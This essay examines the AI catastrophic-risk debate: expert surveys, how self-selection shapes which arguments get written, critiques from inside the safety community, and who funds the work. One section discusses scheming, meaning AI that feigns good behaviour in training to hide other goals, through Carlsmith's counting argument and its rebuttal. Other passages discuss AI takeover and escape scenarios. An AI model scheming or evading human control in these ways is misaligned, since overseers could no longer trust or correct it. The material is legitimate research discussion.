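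The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a standing panel whose members explain their forecasts in writing. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

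These figures look similar to the AI Impacts medians, but the two groups were estimating different things. The panel's estimate would include a catastrophe that killed a billion people even if humanity recovered, but not a permanent loss of control that killed nobody. The panel also isn't a sample of AI researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report from the same panel, lists 277 experts, only 63 of them computer scientists. Most of the others were economists, industry professionals or think-tank staff. So the panel is modest evidence that people outside computer science who have considered the question also see the risk as small but real, and that their estimates depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve.

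In another study, 272 experts gave a more alarming estimate, a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). This doesn't contradict the panel, because gaining a capability is much easier than killing a tenth of humanity. But someone could easily pick either the frightening or the reassuring figure and call it what experts believe.

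### A loosely held middle position

The typical silent researcher probably thinks AI could cause a permanent catastrophe but is unlikely to. I would call that the best reading of the evidence, except that the same people seem to think the public is confused.

 

In 2023, 55% of those who answered a survey question attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can think that most public fears are misplaced but that a small part of the danger is real, as many did in Field's survey.

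Their answers about particular steps of the argument are mixed too. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's case that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of 11 traits. The median respondent rated only one of them, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. That trait is central to many versions of the AI risk argument, so a fair number of researchers seem to doubt one of its main premises without having published their reasons.

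The researchers surveyed don't seem to hold these views firmly. Only 10% had given the social effects of superhuman AI "a great deal" of thought, and the median answer doubled when the wording of the question changed. When asked about long-run effects, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. Since so few respondents had thought hard about the subject, 5% may just be a convenient way to express a small chance, though the steady median could also reflect settled conviction.

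Opinions may also have changed since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, and people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

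The field has plenty of potential critics, and none of this suggests that careful rebuttals are scarce because researchers agree with the argument. About 42% of the people who answered the question on long-run effects in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. That is more than 1,100 researchers in one survey, and if sceptics were less likely to answer, their share of the field is higher. But many of their colleagues give a figure like 5% or 10%. They have little reason to write on either side, because they don't think they can refute the argument and aren't convinced enough to defend it.

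## How does self-selection shape which arguments get written?

Researchers who think catastrophe is possible but unlikely mostly leave the debate to people with stronger views. Most people who write about AI risk at length kept reading about it after others had stopped. Because people choose whether to enter the debate, those who write are not a random sample of those who could. This self-selection can make the case for catastrophe look stronger on paper than it would look to a random group who had studied it, even if everyone involved is honest.

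### People who stop listening

In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the LessWrong user Noosphere89 (2025) quotes a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell that describes how self-selection could work. Someone meets an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, and hears a first round of arguments for it. How convincing these seem depends on their real strength plus a random error. People who find them weak leave. The others raise their remaining objections, a believer answers with a second round of arguments, and some of the listeners leave again. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim. But the later arguments reached only people who happened to find the earlier ones convincing. Trammell points out that if randomly chosen people had to hear all the arguments, most would not be persuaded.

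He finds the effect more disturbing when the case is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a ten-step argument, and each step persuades 80% of the people who hear it, regardless of how they judged the other steps. People who reject a step stop listening, so 200 leave after the first step, 160 after the second and 128 after the third. Only 134 people reach the last step, and 107 of them accept it (0.8<sup>10</sup> is about 0.107). So 80% of those who hear the whole argument believe it, although only about 11% of the original 1,000 accept every step.

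The believers also seem to have good grounds for dismissing everyone who left, because each of the 893 doubters rejected a step that 80% of people accept. A believer could debate each doubter in turn, and most of the audience would side with the believer every time. But the believers are in effect treating all ten steps as certain. A careful listener who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only an 11% chance.

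None of this shows that the believers are wrong, because a sound argument could lose just as many people at each step. Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few people are far better than everyone else at seeing the truth early. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell a small group like that from one that has filtered out its critics.

### When the steps are not independent

People who are comfortable with speculation about future machines probably tend to accept more of the steps than people who dislike it. Suppose half of the 1,000 people accept each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The average across all 1,000 is still 80%, but now 306 people accept all ten steps, and 299 of them come from the more accepting half. Of the people who reach the last step, 94% accept it, because most of those who would have rejected it have already left.

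In an exchange that Noosphere89 quotes, the blogger 1a3orn concludes from this that a movement whose case has a weak early stage will face fewer objections to its later claims, because the weak stage drives critics away. 1a3orn compares this to an advance-fee scam, in which an implausible first message ensures that only credulous people reply. A rude leader can have the same effect, because critics don't bother to read the leader's work, and the followers notice that nobody has refuted it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because sets of beliefs with this structure survive better than others.

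Self-selection may explain why critics of AI risk arguments before 2023 rarely asked whether AI could defeat governments and armies. A computer scientist who thinks human-level AI is a century away, or that machines will never have goals, has no reason to ask. Most people who do consider the question have already accepted the earlier steps of the argument.

Believers may also have reached the same conclusion by different routes. *Varieties of Doom* objects that people use "doom" as an abstraction that combines different outcomes and different accounts of how they would come about. If that is right, the number of believers overstates how many people any single argument has persuaded, and refuting one argument would not change many of their minds.

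### Apologists and biologists

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he was uneasy about very high estimates of the danger from AI, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments for the risk, and that no community had put similar effort into finding arguments against it. His own estimate was about 10%, so he wasn't dismissing the risk.

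Sempere also described how some people worried about AI catastrophe had noticed that newcomers each have their own unusual reason for rejecting the argument, and that discussing these reasons individually could win them over. The contest is uneven, in Sempere's account, because a newcomer with one objection faces a whole community's arguments and usually loses, while nobody collects all the newcomers' objections and weighs them together.

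He quoted a discussion at Samotsvety, a forecasting group, in which one of his colleagues compared the AI risk community to Christian apologists. Apologists can sincerely feel that they are winning, because they have answered all the common objections and their opponents mostly haven't heard the answers. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting its defenders, so even a fair-minded reader will often find the apologists' arguments better prepared. Someone in the discussion also mentioned Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, which can take a modern reader some time to understand and longer to find the flaws in.

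The forecasters themselves offered evolution as a counterexample. Its defenders were right, and they built a large online archive of answers to creationists, who often seemed not to have read it. A one-sided archive can therefore exist whether the belief it defends is true or false. The forecasters suggested checking instead whether better-informed people tend to favour one side. That works for evolution because biologists learn the subject as part of their training, whether or not they care about creationism. It works less well for AI risk because Trammell's model predicts a link between knowledge and worry, like the weak one in Field's survey, even if the argument is flawed.

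Another remark Sempere quoted from the discussion may explain the missing rebuttals better than the rest. A person who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is below one in a million will probably go and do something else. If pressed for reasons, that person would probably give poor ones, which proponents can already answer well. But if the same person had to spend years on the question, the result might compete with the best work on the other side. Readers today are therefore comparing arguments that proponents have improved for two decades with objections that skeptics dropped after an afternoon.

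### A long list of arguments

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges recommends 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* for making a good case that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. As Gyges presents it, people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument convinced them.

A long list of arguments can mislead when many of them repeat the same idea. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a sceptic starts from a 13% chance of doom and counts all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. The sceptic groups them because most of them rephrase a single thought, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Doubling the odds raises 13% to 23%, somewhat less than the sceptic's own figure of about 30%. A reader who mistook ten rephrasings for ten independent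 arguments would double the odds ten times and go from 13% to over 99%.

Sceptics also compile lists of arguments. *Against AI As An Existential Risk* tries to collect all the best ones on their side, including the argument that long-winded arguments tend to fail. A commenter called this a daring claim for a 5,000-word essay, and thought that collecting every argument on one side was bound to let in weak ones. Gyges was more careful, choosing texts that overlap little and that would each, if wrong, make the case for doom considerably stronger. But Gyges chose them to rebut the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. One reader of *Against Doom and Pause AI*, a version of the list posted on LessWrong, objected that most worried people think doom is likely, not inevitable.

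### Does the filter matter?

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, replied to Sempere at length. He agreed that selection happens but thought it a minor factor. He wrote that every widespread claim passes through some filter. People probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, for example, but we can still judge whether those sentences are true. We would also expect many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were good and people had noticed. So the number of arguments means little without a model of who is arguing and why. Without one, critics could dismiss proponents as biased if they gave many arguments and as unconvincing if they gave few.

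Bensinger thought the incentives favored optimism instead. MIRI's founders originally wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and their friends were enthusiastic about technology, so they had social reasons to stay optimistic. Machine learning researchers, who are far more numerous, had reasons to describe their work as safe. Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding evidence, just as he didn't need a conspiracy to explain the many medieval proofs of God. I find Sempere more persuasive here. MIRI's history makes it harder to argue that its founders changed their minds out of convenience, but it is weak evidence about the people who joined later, many of whom came because the arguments had already convinced them.

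Bensinger also argued that after decades of dispute, selection adds only a few minutes to a reader's search for the other side's arguments. He thought an imbalance of effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. This is true of objections stated in outline, since Yampolskiy's catalogue alone names 60. But Bensinger himself thought the effort on the sceptical side had been shallower, and had produced the kind of argument that suits an opinion piece or a chat at work. A search will find those arguments, but not the ones that were never written, such as a paper that would have taken a sceptical neuroscientist two years.

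A commenter raised a different problem with the drop-out model. If believers in a flawed argument merely happened to accept every step, one more good counterargument should win over many of them. In the ten-step example, adding an eleventh step that persuaded only 80% of the 107 believers would lose about 21 of them. But we expect people with unusual beliefs to be especially hard to persuade. The commenter suspected that systematic biases lead people to such beliefs more than bad luck does, and noted that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others.

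This is a good objection to the assumption that errors are random and independent, but it doesn't count against selection. In the version where half the audience is more accepting, an eleventh step would remove only 17 of the 306 believers, or about 6%, because selection has left a group inclined to accept such steps. If the community worried about AI is at all like this, a careful rebuttal might change few minds within it, and that would be only weak evidence that the rebuttal was bad.

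### Bad answers as evidence

Reading critics' replies made some people more worried. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, a LessWrong user called Raemon recalls hesitating at first, because the case was complicated and a clever arguer might have made it convincing even if it were false. Raemon's mind changed over four years, partly because the critics who replied, including people like Robin Hanson, didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon thinks some more recent critics have addressed most of those points.

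Noosphere89 responded by sharing Andy Masley's essay *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, which gives the example of a new convert to Marxism. Many people object to Marxism, but few of them know enough economics and history to explain what is wrong with its theory of value. The convert will therefore hear mostly bad objections, whether or not Marxism is true. Masley thinks the convert's only mistake is to become more confident as a result.

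Noosphere89 applies this to the early debate about AI. Around 2007 and 2008, people arguing that AI was dangerous refuted two popular objections: that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, and that a machine wouldn't harm people unless it hated them or someone had programmed it to kill. Seeing these objections refuted made some people more worried. Noosphere89 thinks they were wrong to update this way, because people would have made the same bad objections even if there had been no danger.

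Masley is surely right about the average critic. Suppose average critics argue badly 95% of the time against a sound argument and 90% of the time against a flawed one. A bad reply then favors the argument being sound by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. But Hanson is an expert who has thought about the question for years, and such a critic should do noticeably better against a flawed argument than a sound one. If one would reply badly to 80% of sound arguments and 50% of flawed ones, the ratio is 1.6, which is modest evidence.

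The harder problem is that Raemon had to decide which replies were bad. Anyone who has accepted all ten steps of an argument will think that every doubter made a mistake somewhere. Hanson's exchange with Yudkowsky passes the four tests for a careful rebuttal, so a reader who thinks critics like Hanson missed the point should at least ask whether others would agree. Masley recommends looking for critics who know the basic facts and aren't arguing out of loyalty to a group. As a simpler check, one commenter proposed that anyone with a controversial opinion should be able to name their best critic.

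### Who builds AI

Self-selection also affects who builds AI, because people who expect it to cause a catastrophe may never enter the field or may leave. Suppose 1,000 people consider a career in machine learning, 300 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and half of those 300 stay away. The worried share falls from 30% of those who considered the field to 18% of those who joined it (150 out of 850). A survey of the researchers who joined would underrepresent the worried people, even if every researcher answered.

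Those who stay may also want to feel comfortable about their work, which could influence what they believe. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, people in AI are under strong psychological tension, and ideas that relieve it will spread among them. The paper's main example is successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place. This explanation is plausible but has little measurement behind it, and a similar one would fit a safety researcher whose career would make little sense if the danger were imaginary.

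Self-selection clearly doesn't keep all worried people out of AI companies, since some join because they fear the technology and hope to make it safer. Academics and people in industry gave the same median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which suggests that worried researchers aren't avoiding companies in large numbers. The survey can't measure how many people avoided the field altogether.

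We can't assume that the two filters cancel out, because they affect different kinds of evidence. One produces a large body of writing by people the argument persuaded. The other may keep some of the most worried people out of the large workforce building AI, most of whom write nothing about the risk. Someone who reads the literature will probably come away too worried, and someone who defers to the people building AI may not be worried enough.

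### How much less confident should a reader be?

Hrishikesh Joshi, who argued that experts must answer even bad objections, also wrote *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*. It argues that if people are pressured not to share evidence against a claim, anyone who knows about the pressure should usually be less confident in the claim than the visible evidence alone would justify.

He imagines three engineers in charge of a dam that local officials are proud of. All three know the same two reasons to think the dam will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break, but none of them mentions it because doubts are unwelcome. Each engineer weighs two reasons against one and concludes that the dam is safe, even though together they know three reasons to think it will break. An engineer who notices the pressure should suspect that the others are holding something back,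 and should be less confident that the dam is safe even without knowing what it is they haven't said.

Sempere's newcomers resemble these engineers, since each has a separate objection and nobody combines them. Unlike the engineers, though, most of the newcomers keep quiet because they have lost interest, not because they are afraid. There still seems to be some social pressure on both sides. Sempere felt that his social circle expected him to accept Nate Soares's argument that multiplying the probabilities of several steps makes estimates too low. Bensinger thought that in machine learning, giving even a 10% chance of doom might make a person sound crazy.

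Joshi's other example shows why the size of the discount is hard to settle. A person shakes a jar of 100 red and blue marbles, takes ten from the top, and gets eight blue and two red. If the sample is fair, most of the marbles in the jar are probably blue. But if the red ones are heavier, they tend to sink. If a red marble is half as likely as a blue one to end up near the top, the sample suggests that about 67% of the marbles are blue. If it is a quarter as likely, the sample suggests an even split, and if it is a tenth as likely, about 71% are red. Joshi adds that a magnet above the jar might cancel the effect if the red marbles contained iron, but someone who didn't know the magnet's strength should still be less sure than before.

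Nobody knows the equivalent of these weights for AI risk. To work out a discount, a reader would need to know how many people rejected the argument, how many of them had a reason they never published, and how good those reasons would have become with years of work. The missing reasons might mostly be bad, in which case their absence does little harm. Arguments also differ in strength and overlap, so a reader can't simply count them.

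The choice of discount makes a large difference. If the arguments move a reader's estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 50%, they multiply the odds by 19, which is a little over four doublings. If the reader attributes a quarter of those doublings to the one-sided supply of arguments and removes them, the estimate falls to 32%. Removing half gives 19%, and removing three-quarters gives 10%. Trammell's model doesn't determine which discount to choose. All three estimates remain above 5% because a one-sided supply of arguments is a reason to give those arguments less weight, not evidence that their conclusion is false.

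The discount should also be larger for some steps than for others. Sempere said experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but weak or fuzzy arguments would do so much less. Noosphere89 likewise thinks the best protection against selection is feedback from reality, or a subject where outsiders can easily check the work. So the discount should be small for anything researchers can test on existing systems, such as whether training produces goals nobody intended. It should be largest for the claim that superhuman systems could defeat governments and armies, which nobody can test yet.

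## Can criticism from inside the AI safety community replace outside rebuttals?

Many people who reject the AI risk argument early never develop their objections. But several of the most careful criticisms of the AI safety community's arguments come from people who belong to it, receive its funding or broadly agree with it. If their work is as good as outside rebuttals would have been, the shortage of outside rebuttals matters much less.

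### Karnofsky and the silent experts

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Karnofsky was sympathetic to the cause. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he was much less impressed by the institute.

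Karnofsky (2012) made three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, two of which concerned the institute's plan to develop a theory that would let designers give a powerful AI goals people could live with. He thought that switching on such an AI would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the theory would probably be irrelevant because the institute's picture of future AI was so specific.

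His best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between agents and tools. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and takes it. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Nearly all software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that advanced AI could too. He complained that proponents simply assumed otherwise. For example, in a 2008 paper that people often recommended to him, Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals that it pursues by acting in the world.

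The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser described improvements in how the institute was run, and Yudkowsky responded to the point about tools. He agreed that tools might be somewhat safer but thought a safe one would not be much easier to design, because most mathematical designs for a powerful AI are dangerous whatever people call them. A systems administrator replied that, in practice, once a program answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same, selling chatbots first and agents later.

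Karnofsky explains in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that he eventually changed his mind about the risk, largely because he came to interpret experts' silence differently. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed the institute's arguments, and until about 2012 he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. He guessed that one of these was the difference between tools and agents. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar silence. The institute told GiveWell (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, had found nobody, and was now a donor.

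After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky heard more about AI researchers' opinions. Most of the researchers seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, and seemed to have no concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the book received a lot of praise, and he found the criticisms he read unconvincing. He also saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools, so he gave it less weight. By early 2015 he had concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

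Karnofsky may again have read too much into silence. Many respondents in Field's survey also expected future AIs to be tools, so the idea may have been common among researchers who never wrote it down. But he also doubted the idea because newer training methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and the spread of AI agents since then supports him on that.

### Garfinkel and the brain in a box

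Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him at length about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments. These often involved a "brain in a box", a single system far more capable than anything people had dealt with before. Garfinkel expected AI to improve in smaller steps, so people would meet milder versions of the problem first and could learn from them.

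He also questioned whether abilities and goals develop separately. A cleaning robot gets better at cleaning partly by learning what its owner wants, so it is hard to imagine a superb cleaning robot that hasn't learned what counts as a mess. If most AI systems improve this way, a system with superhuman abilities and terrible goals is less likely than the classic arguments suggest. Russell's objection to Brooks applies here too, since a machine can understand what people want without having any reason to do it.

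One listener reported lowering their estimate of the chance that a takeoff would last less than six months from 10–30% to 5–20%. A defender of the classic arguments recorded 80 minutes of video in response, and complained in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* that an interview suits this kind of analysis less well than an article. Others thought the old arguments were sound in the abstract and that people had merely applied them too literally. Garfinkel warned those who moved on to newer arguments that if the community had only recently noticed important problems in the old ones, it might be bad at judging their replacements too.

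### Two gaps in the basic case

Grace's 2022 essay lists 16 gaps and counterarguments. One concerns Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. He argued that if designers left out a single thing people care about, such as avoiding boredom, a powerful AI might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

Grace answers that this happens if someone deletes a value entirely, which is little evidence about what happens if values are slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI trained on photographs almost never does. Grace thinks people who write down human values from memory make the same kind of mistake as the child, while a system that learns values from many examples might make only small errors. Nobody knows how small the errors would have to be. She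 makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values it was trained on, since its real goals could be almost anything.

A commenter replied that testing whether a machine has learned human values is much harder than testing whether it can recognize a face. This is a good reply, but it changes the worry from whether machines can learn human values to mainly whether people can check that they have.

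Grace also disputes the argument, often made by proponents, that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would therefore dominate people. She thinks people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, struggles all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, has more power because he lives in a society where he can order drinks from across the ocean.

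If that is right, we shouldn't expect a machine slightly cleverer than any person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years. A slightly superhuman AI would probably have to gain influence through the economy, where its owners might keep whatever it earned and other people might refuse to trust it.

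Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other, so her argument works better against a sudden takeover by a few systems than against a gradual one by many. Still, few outside critics had examined this step so closely.

### Counting possible minds

Proponents worry that an AI might behave well during training to hide a different goal, which they call scheming. The researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting it. Almost any goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well sincerely needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

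Belrose and Pope responded with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Suppose someone trains a neural network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. A network trained on 992 of the pairs could get all of those right and give any answers to the rest. Almost all of these possible sets of answers are wrong for nearly every pair, so counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums. In fact, networks trained this way learn to add.

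Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately produced networks which were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. So ordinary training somehow avoids the bad networks, however many there are.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post that continues the dispute, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's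 two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI has a separate component that holds its goal. They think its behaviour is more fundamental, and that talk of goals is a way of summarizing that behaviour.

Carlsmith told them he preferred a looser version of the argument. In this version, training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why it won't happen. They answered that people once had the same vague reason to expect networks to fail on new examples. But engineers know from testing that networks do well on new examples, and a schemer would also do well on tests. The parody shows that counting is a poor guide to what training produces,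 but it doesn't show that training produces sincere systems.

The dispute has since narrowed. The later post's author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI. A commenter objected that under almost any description of the possible goals, friendly ones make up a tiny share. The author replied that very few possible organisms as clever as a mouse would have legs, yet evolution easily produces legs. The two now seem to agree that the details of training matter most.

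### Reviewers by invitation

David Thorstad wrote several critical papers while at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group with close ties to effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. In one of them, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes the idea that self-improving AI would keep accelerating, partly because discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances.

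*High risk, low reward* accepts, for the sake of argument, that the danger is great. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, so at a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1*v*, a tenth of the value of one century, however large *r* is. This result no longer holds if the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, as many people worried about AI expect. Thorstad's calculation doesn't contradict any of the three steps in Grace's outline, but it gives a reason to doubt how much follows from them.

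Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI invited criticism more directly. It divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky then helped run, commissioned and published reviews of the report. The reviewers gave their own probabilities, so readers could see which steps they disagreed about. Thorstad's overall estimate was below one in a million, Garfinkel's was below 1%, and Nate Soares's was above 75%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

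### The case for relying on insiders

These critics were familiar with the arguments they criticized. Before publishing, Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and talked extensively with the institute's supporters. People who hear the best-known counterarguments at work are also more likely to answer them in print.

Inside critics also have an audience. Muehlhauser and Carlsmith both commented on drafts of essays criticizing their work, and at least some readers changed their estimates. An insider's report of a flaw may also be more credible than an outsider's, because the insider had less reason to look for it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that people who share his basic premises have "a unique sort of usefulness" as critics, and that people who reject them can contribute insights and abilities that he and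 his colleagues lack.

### Sceptics by local standards

The second half of Karnofsky's remark raises a problem, because most of the insiders known as sceptics still think the danger is serious. In the forecasters' discussion that Sempere quoted, one participant said that "Garfinkel and Shah still think AI is a very big deal", and thought that treating these two as the sceptical end of the debate showed how far the debate had moved from what educated people generally believe. Grace is still concerned too, despite the gaps she found. Karnofsky, the community's most prominent critic in 2012, now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he put the odds of things going well at roughly even if humanity stays as reckless as it is now.

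This could mean that people who study the argument closely find it hard to dismiss, or that anyone who dismisses it stops being an insider. The reviews of Carlsmith's report suggest that a wider range of opinion appears when someone asks for it. Thorstad, for example, gave his very low estimate in a review that Open Philanthropy commissioned.

Some critics leave the safety community and keep writing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu all worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and has many readers in the safety community, before starting a company that aims to automate most work. They then published an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complaining that it doesn't lay out its premises clearly. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2012, when he said the arguments of Yudkowsky's institute were too vague to refute. But readers now have an obvious reason to discount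 what the three say, because they run a company that wants to automate work. Readers would not have had that reason when the three were researchers at Epoch. Nobody knows how many people leave without writing anything, because they are much harder to find.

### Ten reviewers with the same blind spot

Critics who read the same essays and work with the same people may overlook the same mistakes. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 50% chance of being sound, and ten reviewers then examine it and find nothing wrong. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and never reports a flaw that isn't there. If they work independently, the chance that all ten would miss a real flaw is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so the reader should be about 97% confident in the argument.

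Now suppose that all ten share an assumption they never question, and that if the argument has a flaw, there is a 40% chance that it lies in that assumption. The chance that all ten would miss a flaw rises to 42% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.03), and the reader should be only 71% confident in the argument.

| Reviewers who found no flaw | Chance that all would miss a real flaw | Probability that the argument is sound |
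|---|---|---|
| Ten independent reviewers | 3% | 97% |
| Ten who share an assumption | 42% | 71% |
| One hundred who share an assumption | 40% | 71% |
| Ten who share an assumption, and one outsider | 29% | 77% |

Adding 90 more reviewers with the same blind spot hardly helps. Adding one outsider who is no better at finding flaws, but might find one anywhere, helps considerably more. These numbers are invented, and outsiders can share a blind spot too. Machine learning researchers, for instance, may all assume that testing would reveal a dangerous system before its release.

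### Steps and concepts

Insiders are good at testing a particular step in an argument because they and the people they criticize understand it the same way. Belrose and Pope could take Carlsmith's counting argument as he worded it, build a parallel argument with a false conclusion, and get a specific answer from him. The reviewers of his report could dispute one probability without disputing the others.

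Insiders are less reliable on the choice of concepts. Anyone who accepted Omohundro's definition could ask whether an AI's goals would be good or bad, but not whether it would have goals at all. Karnofsky noticed this, and Belrose and Pope went further by doubting that goals are separate things inside an AI. So insiders can question the concepts they work with, but this is difficult while writing for people who use those concepts every day. Sempere suspects that ideas such as a drive for world domination came from imagining AI systems quite unlike today's, and he isn't sure which of those ideas still apply.

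Some of the most basic disagreements are about which questions to ask. Someone who has spent years estimating how fast AI could improve itself is unlikely to decide, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that the question hardly matters.

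## How much of the imbalance comes from money and institutions?

Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking AI while working for Open Philanthropy, and the same foundation commissioned the reviews that criticized it. A machine learning professor who thinks the argument is wrong is paid to do other work. This difference could lead proponents to write far more than critics, even if money never changed anyone's mind.

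### What AI safety funders pay for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which mostly means bringing more people into the field. Coefficient Giving expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion.

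Much of this money pays for technical research, not for arguments that AI is dangerous. The foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Epoch AI, where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu used to work, will get $68 million over three years, so the same funder has helped support people who became prominent critics. The foundation also gave $10 million to Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, whose advisory panel includes the undecided Gowers. Still, secure funding increases the number of researchers who have time to write essays and answer objections.

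The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and plans to give $20–40 million in 2026. Its 2025 round came to about $35 million, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Some of its grants more directly fund arguments that AI is dangerous. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* records a grant of about $2 million to the group that wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of how AI could escape human control. The same list includes $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell that studies responsible AI.

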